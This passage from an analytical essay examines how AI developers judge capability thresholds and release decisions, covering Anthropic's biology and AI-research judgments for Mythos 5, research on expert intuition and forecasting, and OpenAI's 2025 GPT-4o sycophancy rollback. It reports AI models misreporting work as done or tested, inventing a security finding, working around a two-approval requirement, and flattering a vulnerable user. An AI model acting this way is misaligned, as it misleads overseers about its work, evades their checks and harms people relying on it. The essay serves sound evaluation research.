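No known pattern fit the results, so Anthropic, like the naval officers, needed a story that explained both the high scores and the bad judgment. It came to see Mythos 5 as a powerful assistant that could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances. But it judged the model too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most kinds of world-class expertise. Anthropic placed the model near the border of CB-2 and added that replacing a world-class expert "may now be possible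 in a few areas".

That last admission is where a reasonable evaluator could most easily disagree with Anthropic's conclusion. A team that already has most of the skills it needs only requires a model that can replace the specialist it lacks. If the missing expertise falls in one of those few areas, the model may have crossed the threshold for that team, even if it is weak elsewhere. Anthropic's conclusion makes more sense if the threshold requires the model to replace experts across most of the work. The definition covers the whole process from design to deployment, which supports Anthropic's reading, but it also refers to recruiting "one of" the specialists, which supports the stricter reading that replacing one is enough.

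Another disagreement could arise over how to treat the model's weaknesses. If the model rarely has original ideas but a competent biologist on the team has them, the team might succeed where the model alone would fail. The generalists in the plant-disease exercise did well with a model that had the same weaknesses. Anthropic could reply that they were designing a defense on paper, where mistakes had few consequences, and that errors would have hurt their results in a real laboratory. Neither side can settle this without an experiment that would be unsafe to run.

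The judgment also depends on the burden of proof. For CB-1, Anthropic said it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It did not apply that default to CB-2, where it weighed the evidence on each side and decided the model fell short. Under the CB-1 rule, Mythos 5 would probably have been treated as having crossed CB-2 too, because the evidence against crossing was real but hardly compelling. A practical reason to treat the two differently is that Anthropic already had safeguards for CB-1, so a false alarm there would do little harm.

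An evaluator could also be more confident than Anthropic that the model fell short of the threshold. The best evidence that it crossed the threshold came from six pairs working on a crop disease, and the sequence tests measured skills far removed from producing a finished weapon. Most of the tests with human participants used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed. Anthropic expected that version to be about as capable as the final one but did not compare them directly.

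Anthropic restricted some of Fable 5's biology abilities even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses this case to argue that companies should set warning levels between the main thresholds. The levels would depend on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon. They would at least give evaluators an agreed way to describe a model that can replace experts in a few areas but not in most.

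### Could the model replace Anthropic's researchers?

The other difficult judgment was whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Anthropic judged that neither condition held. Mythos 5 had passed the human cut-offs on all but one of the automated research tasks, so the company no longer relied on those tasks and gave most weight to its staff's daily use of the model.

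Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the company said the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. To support this, Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. It had Claude search the transcripts for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, then group them. Anthropic published one example from each of five groups.

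| Problem | Uses (of 886) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an unchecked guess as fact | 41 (4.6%) | Reported a software release as healthy after checking for only one type of error |
| Reporting work as done or checked when it was not | 16 (1.8%) | Claimed to have tested a reporting tool from end to end, but it failed as soon as the user ran it |
| Working around a block | 9 (1.0%) | Tried to list a person as the author of its code so that the change would need one approval instead of two |
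| Ignoring an instruction or required step | 4 (0.5%) | Used a screenshot tool that might have interrupted the user's video meeting, although its notes contained a safer method |
| Inventing details | 3 (0.3%) | Reported a security flaw from a test it had never run |

In the first example, Claude then underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20, and the user had to question its account several times. These cases show that staff still had to check the model's work. Anthropic gave no comparison with human researchers, so it is unclear how often they would make similar mistakes. The search could only find problems visible in a transcript, and an error that nobody noticed would be hard to spot later. So although the most common problem appeared in fewer than one use in 20, that low rate is weak evidence that the work didn't need checking.

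Daily use has an advantage over a benchmark because people are doing the work that the threshold is about. But staff may give the model only the jobs they expect it to do well, which would hide failures. And as long as a person keeps correcting the model, nobody learns what it would do if left alone for several weeks. The published examples also mostly concern engineering. Anthropic says this is because much AI research depends on it, but deciding which research question is worth asking is harder to capture in a transcript than engineering is.

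To assess whether AI development was accelerating dramatically, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the trend set by earlier frontier models on the Anthropic ECI, a single number that combines scores from many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (uncertainty range 157 to 165), and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9 (156 to 163). Both were above the earlier trend line by a similar amount. Anthropic reasoned that if AI were speeding up its own development, Mythos 5 would have moved further from the line, so it interpreted Mythos Preview's jump as a one-time shift. This is reasonable, but the uncertainty ranges were wide, and one more model can hardly distinguish a single jump from the start of faster growth. Anthropic also cited internal measures showing that its research had sped up by much less than a factor of two, but it kept most of them private for competitive reasons.

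METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. These tasks did not let METR establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR believed the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic correctly described METR's conclusion as consistent with its own, but METR had also relied on general trends and on evidence Anthropic supplied.

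### Staff surveys in earlier system cards

Anthropic had asked its staff about this question before. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a survey of 18 employees who were among the most prolific users of the model in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. None of them believed the model could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job. Opus 4.5's benchmark scores were just high enough that Anthropic could no longer easily rule out this ability, so the survey helped it decide.

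Eighteen people giving the same answer is stronger evidence than one person's impression, but their answers may not be independent, because they worked at the same company, used the same tool and may have discussed the model with one another. If they shared a mistaken idea of what an entry-level researcher does, asking more of their colleagues would not have corrected it. Still, they had no obvious reason to underrate their employer's product, and people who use a model constantly are well placed to know its failures.

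In a later survey, in April 2026, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. METR, quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, puts the geometric mean of their answers at around four times. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. Both figures can be right, because someone who writes code four times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for a colleague to choose the next one. However, METR suspected that staff had overestimated the benefit to themselves.

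The surveys cannot be used directly as evidence about Mythos 5 because the threshold changed. In 2025 Anthropic asked about replacing one entry-level researcher, but by June 2026 the threshold covered its whole research staff, so a model could pass the earlier test and fail the later one. Anthropic gave no survey figures when it explained its June judgment. It relied on a general account of daily use, so an outsider cannot tell whether any employees disagreed.

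### How Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic answered both questions the same way in September. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August says the company had updated both thresholds since its previous risk report, but the June and September system cards define the thresholds in almost the same words, so the judgments are comparable.

On weapons, Anthropic repeated the plant-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1, using three generalist pairs and two specialist pairs. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist pair outscored one specialist pair on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the model largely closed the gap between generalists and specialists but left specialists with a modest edge, because they could spot technical details that it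 missed. This interpretation is more cautious than the one Anthropic gave in June, and it fits both results. The reversal between the two exercises also shows that a ranking of only five or six pairs is weak evidence.

The expert ratings showed no clear advance over Mythos 5. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means its help is comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 still had the faults it had found in Mythos 5, and it listed two more, misrepresenting published findings and misjudging how much detail a laboratory plan needs. Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were worse in the version the experts tested than in the final model, and this modestly lowered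 its confidence.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees with the result but questions the quality of the evidence. It objects that the judgment may have depended on fewer than ten experts and that no outside group had checked the biological and chemical findings. It also estimates that people in the RNA test had two to ten times as many resources as the model. If so, the model's score may understate what it could do with more. That would weaken the case that the model fell short, though Anthropic had based that case mainly on the model's poor judgment.

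For AI research, Anthropic again relied most on daily use but added a test called CoBench. The test gives the model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at an earlier date, and the model has to find the cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it treated Mythos 5.1's result as further evidence that the model could not replace them. CoBench is closer to real work than a public benchmark, but finding the cause of a known fault is only part of a researcher's job. METR also saw an unusually large gain on one task about training small language models quickly, though the model remained below expert level on open-ended research. Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

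Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company's results from new exercises on rare earths and on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Phage specialists submitted the highest-rated report, and no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic still found pervasive failures of judgment and decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

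Mowshowitz agreed with the weapons decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. Its decisions are usually good, in his view, but its methods might not show in advance when a model becomes dangerous. The June judgment supports part of this criticism. Anthropic had set cut-offs for individual tests but gave no rule for combining those results with the experts' observations, so no particular score would have settled the question.

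He disputed the decision on AI research. A few days before the launch, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. In June and September, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI. If METR measured the same thing, its best estimate was just below a doubling and its upper estimate was well above it. Examples of the model making mistakes cannot settle whether AI had doubled the pace, because a model that still needs supervision could do so without replacing any researchers.

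## When an expert's intuition deserves weight

Deciding by feel, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does, is reasonable for people with good intuition about the question. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to work out who those people are. Klein had studied fire commanders who recognized what to do within seconds, while Kahneman had spent his career studying the mistakes of confident people. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do in combat. He felt just as sure after figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. The two men expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out a test of expert intuition that both accepted.

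### Kahneman and Klein's argument

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon held that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is seriously ill recognizes the illness the way a small child recognizes a dog, and neither has to be able to list the cues.

If intuition is recognition, it can only be as good as the cues it relies on, so the environment must contain valid cues. A valid cue is something a person could notice that has a stable link to what happens next. A burning building very likely gives signs before it collapses. Public information about a company probably doesn't help predict its share price, because traders would already have acted on it. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands but still improves with practice.

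The expert must also have had the chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so his hunches came true because he was spreading the disease.

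People have intuitions whether or not they meet these conditions, and bad intuitions feel the same as good ones. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, but about half the students at top American universities get it wrong, as do up to 90% at less selective ones. People's confidence depends largely on whether their information fits together, so flimsy reports that repeat one another can make them very sure. Evaluators face this risk whenever several tests share a weakness. For example, five low scores from the same badly chosen prompts are consistent but misleading.

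Skill at one task may not extend to another. Auditors who are good with hard figures, such as unpaid invoices, may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, then carry the confidence they gain into long-term judgments, where they get very little feedback.

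Kahneman and Klein conclude that anyone deciding whether to trust an expert's intuition should ask whether the environment is regular enough to learn and whether the expert has had the chance to learn it, and should disregard how sure the expert is. This test can be hard to apply because nobody can always tell in advance how regular an environment is. The political scientist Philip Tetlock, for example, needed about 15 years to establish that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

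### Where they still disagreed

In a joint interview with McKinsey, Klein and Kahneman disagreed about how far to trust intuition on problems that are unique or nearly so. Klein thought that big business decisions, such as entering a new market, have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, provided they then examine them deliberately. Kahneman was warier of any expert facing a problem they had not dealt with many times. Releasing a model with new abilities is such a problem, so their joint paper does not settle how far to trust a release team's intuition.

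Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about when to use intuition. Kahneman wanted people to gather the facts first, because an early number pulls later estimates toward it. Klein replied that experienced people need a quick first impression to know which facts matter, and that techniques for avoiding errors can hinder insight. He accepted checklists for repetitive work such as preparing an aircraft for takeoff, but doubted their value in ambiguous situations. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in those situations, to curb overconfidence.

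Kahneman's order seems safer for release judgments because evaluators usually have days or weeks, so they can write down what each test shows before anyone offers an overall view. Klein's concern still applies to early warnings, and a team can address it by letting anyone report something odd at any time.

Both recommended the premortem, but Kahneman guessed that it would usually lead people to adjust a plan rather than abandon it. If he was right, a premortem before a launch will produce extra safeguards more often than a delay.

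### Experts compared with formulas

Kahneman's distrust of expert judgment began with a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same things, such as whether a patient would become violent or a student would do well. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had and were still more accurate in almost every case.

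Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, most of them in psychology and medicine. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians' experience did not affect this advantage, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, call formulas "almost invariably" equal or superior, which is accurate, though nearly half of the studies were ties.

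A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests why formulas outperform experts. He asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from 11 personality-test scores, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas had no extra knowledge, but they treated the same scores the same way every time.

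In defense of expert judgment, ShadowBox Training objects that laboratory studies of bias usually test students with no relevant experience. This is a fair point about puzzles such as the bat and ball, but it does not answer Grove and colleagues, whose clinicians did no better with more experience. More persuasively, Kahneman and Klein note that the tasks in studies comparing clinicians with formulas generally offered only weak cues, that the formulas were often wrong too, and that no study found clinicians missing a strong cue the formula had detected. A formula also needs the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, and fairly stable conditions. And people who supervise an automatic system tend to become less watchful.

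Release judgments don't meet most of these requirements. Releases are too few and too varied, and there is no agreed measure of the harm a release caused, so nobody can fit a formula that predicts harm from test scores. Goldberg's method is a more modest option. It imitates the judge, and needs a record of outcomes only when someone wants to check it. If an evaluator has rated several hundred transcripts for dangerous help, those ratings are enough to build an imitation. When the evaluator and the imitation disagree about a new transcript, the evaluator may have seen something unusual or may just be tired, and either is a good reason to read the transcript again. The imitation would copy any mistake the evaluator makes consistently.

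### Noticing that a model's manner has changed

Of the judgments evaluators make, sensing that a new version of a model behaves differently from the old one comes closest to meeting both conditions. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts from one family of models knows how those models usually refuse, how soon they give up and how they describe their own mistakes, all of which is visible in the text. The evaluator can test a hunch the same day by running the old and new versions on the same prompts and trying to tell their outputs apart with the labels hidden.

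A tester's hunch that something is wrong with a model deserves enough weight to start an investigation, even if the tester cannot explain it. Some OpenAI testers had a hunch they could not explain before a 2025 update to GPT-4o that the company later withdrew. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise. The hunch deserves much less weight as a diagnosis, because an odd tone might come from a harmless change of style, a fault in training or an attempt to hide something, and evaluators seldom find out for certain which it was. A tester's feeling that nothing is wrong is also weak evidence, particularly if the model can recognize a test.

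### Judging whether a test drew out a model's full ability

If an evaluator tries to elicit a model's full capabilities and another team later gets a much higher score with better tools, the evaluator learns that the first attempt fell short. If no one does, the evaluator can't tell whether the attempt was thorough or no one has found the right approach yet. Evaluators can therefore become good at recognizing incomplete attempts without learning to recognize complete ones. Their intuition that a score could go higher deserves substantial weight, but their intuition that a model has reached its limit deserves little until a separate team has tried to disprove it.

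Companies could improve the feedback evaluators get on their judgments by giving a second team an extra week on a random sample of tests, or by training a model to conceal an ability and seeing whether evaluators recover it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill, choosing which experiment to try next, against actual results. Each of 24 experts worked on one of eight AI research problems, designing experiments for an AI coding agent to run and using the results to plan the next one, up to a limit of 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Models then did the same. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt at each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). These problems had quick feedback, which favors human intuition. The experts were AI researchers rather than safety evaluators, but the result suggests that test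 teams should ask a strong model for elicitation ideas as well as using their own. If that model is closely related to the one under test, it might hold back for the same reasons.

### Estimating how much a model helps an attacker

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested expert estimates of uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They put 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks.

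For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the wet lab results before they were in. The group included superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
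| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Bad luck in the trial cannot explain the error in the last column. If 27% of people with AI could do the work, about 21 of the 77 in that group would have succeeded, but only 4 did. The virologists know the most about this work and were the furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard the basics are for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, though, the gap between them and the others was not statistically significant.

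The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but it is less clear that they were wrong to expect AI to help. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the estimated effect of AI was a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

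In an earlier survey, experts made the opposite error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. Experts therefore underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. An evaluator who estimates uplift from test scores has to judge both accurately.

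An expert's unaided estimate of uplift therefore deserves little weight, even if the expert is distinguished. Experts are more useful for identifying the steps where people usually fail, so that evaluators can run trials to measure how many people get past them with a model's help. These trials provide some of the missing feedback, but slowly, and evaluators learn little from a trial with novices about what a well-funded team could do.

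### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

Neither condition holds for AI safety evaluators. They have no series of past AI catastrophes from which to learn the warning signs, and they may work for a whole career without finding out whether an estimate was right. Estimates of such risks also vary widely. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference.

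Experts also may not change their estimates in response to evidence as they expect to. In the earlier survey, the median expert said that the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test. AI then matched them, yet the later group, asked about a slightly broader kind of disaster, again gave 0.3%. These were mostly different questions put to different samples, so the experts may not have contradicted themselves, but a company could not safely base a release rule on either number.

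A gut estimate of the chance of catastrophe deserves almost no weight as a measurement. Asking for one can still be useful, because if one evaluator says 1% and another says 0.01%, they can look for the assumption they disagree about.

### How often experts agree

Researchers can also study judgment by checking whether experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

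Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, but it rose from 59% to 68% among judgments that researchers marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly confident judgments in which the scores differed by at least two points, and they allowed comparisons between proposals on different topics. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that a researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. A more common method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

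So the 77% applies to cases selected because one researcher saw a clear winner. On the unselected proposals, experienced people in the same field hardly agreed at all. A researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about questions only an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalize.

The result for strong confidence shows that confident researchers tended to agree with one another after talking. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kahneman and Klein, because ten people drawn from two organizations may share the same mistakes. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, TASTE measures expert preferences rather than results.

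### How well experts have forecast AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd was more bullish than most, but he forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

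Short-term forecasts have gone better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 points too low. That is one benchmark in one year, but companies set capability thresholds in this area.

Forecasters also tend to claim too much precision. Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the right answer.

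Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial and the least accurate on AI progress. They may have some skill at one task that does not carry over to the other. Or they may give cautious answers, which are more accurate when little happens than when a lot does. In either case, an evaluator's good record on one kind of question is a poor reason to trust them on another.

Neither TASTE nor these forecasts measure the skill a release judgment needs. The researchers in TASTE compared research plans without seeing test results or deciding whether to release a model. Todd's forecasters predicted scores and revenue, and someone can predict next year's hacking score exactly without knowing whether a model with that score would make an attack on a hospital more likely.

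### Learning from written forecasts

Todd says his forecasts improved after he found two errors in the early ones. He had given too little weight to a recent speedup, and he had misread slow starts on benchmarks, where a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He could find these errors because he had written down numbers, whereas an evaluator who writes "some risk of a jailbreak" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

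The usual way to grade such numbers is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are five invented forecasts that an evaluator might make before a launch.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
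|---|---|---|---|
| The model will pass a new hacking exercise | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| A second team will raise the score by over 10 points | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Outside testers will break the filters within a month | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| The model will beat its predecessor at biology troubleshooting | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The company will loosen a filter within a month | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.94, which gives a Brier score of 0.188. This is better than always forecasting 50%, but the sample is far too small to prove skill. If the second team had failed to raise the score, the squared error for that forecast would have been 0.09 instead of 0.49, and the average would have dropped to 0.108. At this stage the breakdown is more useful than the total. More than half of the error came from the elicitation question, so the evaluator should watch for the same mistake in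 the next few dozen forecasts.

Release teams can easily compare an evaluator's forecasts with those of AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. If an evaluator cannot beat a bot on questions such as those in the table, a release team has little reason to prefer the evaluator's intuition on such questions. But release judgments depend on conditional questions, such as how much misuse would follow if the company launched with a particular filter. Alexander lists conditional questions among the problems that AI forecasters have yet to master.

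In a decision record, the evaluator writes down the evidence available, the probability, the main reasons for it and what would change the conclusion, all before the outcome is known. In the McKinsey interview, Klein observed that people lose track of how much contrary evidence they have explained away, and he suggested showing them a list. Evaluators could keep that list in the record. A written record also makes it harder to reinterpret a judgment in hindsight. Kahneman warned that lucky risk-takers use hindsight to convince themselves that their gut is wise.

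Evaluators could also practice on past cases. In a ShadowBox exercise, a trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several points, ranks the possible actions or clues at each one and writes down why. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked them and why. ShadowBox Training argues in its primer that people improve through experience and reflection rather than by studying decision theory, but gives no trial results to support this. A trial that measured only trainees' agreement with the panel would not show that their decisions had improved unless the panel was right.

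There is a precedent in medicine. A follow-up to the study of neonatal nurses confirmed the warning signs with nurses at another hospital. The researchers then made a course to teach the signs to new staff. The course spread widely, but Kahneman and Klein give no figures on whether it helped nurses catch more infections.

Safety evaluation has no panel of experts with a proven record, so its training exercises should check trainees' judgments against later facts where they exist. A trainee could receive the evidence on OpenAI's Astra as it stood on August 7, estimate the chance that further tests would show Critical cyber ability, and then learn that they had by September 1. The exercises would also have to include unremarkable cases in which a worrying early result came to nothing, because a trainee who practiced only on famous alarms would learn to expect every alarm to be real.

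### Why catastrophes and safeguards teach so little

These methods work for events that happen often, but they reveal little about forecasts of rare catastrophes. If each release carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, a company would still have an 82% chance of seeing none in 20 releases. If the risk were 0.1%, that chance would be 98%. The first risk is ten times the second, but 20 releases without a catastrophe favor the lower figure by a factor of only 1.2. The Brier score doesn't solve this, because an evaluator who always forecasts 0% gets a perfect score until a catastrophe occurs.

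When safeguards succeed, evaluators get worse feedback on their judgments. Suppose an evaluator warns that a model would give attackers serious help, the company adds filters, and nothing happens. The filters may have stopped an attack, or no capable attacker may have tried. The outcome doesn't test the warning, because the public never had the model without filters. The evaluator may take the outcome as proof that the filters worked, while a colleague who thought they were unnecessary may take it as proof of that view. Both may then be more confident when they judge the next release.

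Companies can get some feedback by scoring forecasts of events they can soon observe, such as how many dangerous requests the filters will block, whether outside testers will get past the filters, and whether a supervised team can complete a harmless version of the task with the filters off. Evaluators could become skilled at these forecasts within a year or two. That skill would not necessarily extend to estimating the chance of catastrophe, which also depends on who the attackers are and what other obstacles they face.

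## What to do when a tester feels that something is wrong

A hunch about how a model behaves can be checked much sooner than an estimate of catastrophic risk. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company launched the update anyway, and within three days it was clear that the testers had noticed a real problem.

### The GPT-4o update

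OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of a model update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. Besides flattering people, the updated model reinforced their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

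Before the launch, most of the evidence looked good. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Experienced staff then talked with the model at length. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

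OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

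The A/B test with users was weaker evidence than it seemed because it used the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had made part of the reward in training. OpenAI thinks this change probably made the sycophancy worse. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test whether or not its advice was good. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on pleasing users.

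Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the testers had already named the fault, the company only had to measure it, and Georgetown Law lists public test sets for doing so. If they had only a vague feeling that something was wrong, someone first had to find the cause.

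### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

There is good evidence that OpenAI began to measure sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports progress in reducing it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's method, which was to score the model's responses in realistic conversations and use the score as a reward in training. That fills the gap in the April tests, but a score becomes a less independent check once a company trains a model to improve it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test for emotional reliance on the model, introduced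 in October 2025. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) come from offline evaluations unless the card notes otherwise, and this is the kind of test that missed the problem with GPT-4o.

It is much harder to tell whether testers' unease now has more influence. There seems to be no public example of OpenAI delaying a later launch because of it, though the public would probably not learn of a few days' delay to an unannounced update. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them. It also asked who had approved the April launch, which OpenAI did not specify in its account.

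### Why false alarms matter

OpenAI mentioned that a few testers had disliked the update after it failed in public, and would have had no reason to do so if it had gone well. The company said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the past year, but it did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they felt uneasy every time, the company could not have learned anything new from their unease in April. The case shows that a hunch can be right when the tests are wrong, but not that a hunch should always stop a release.

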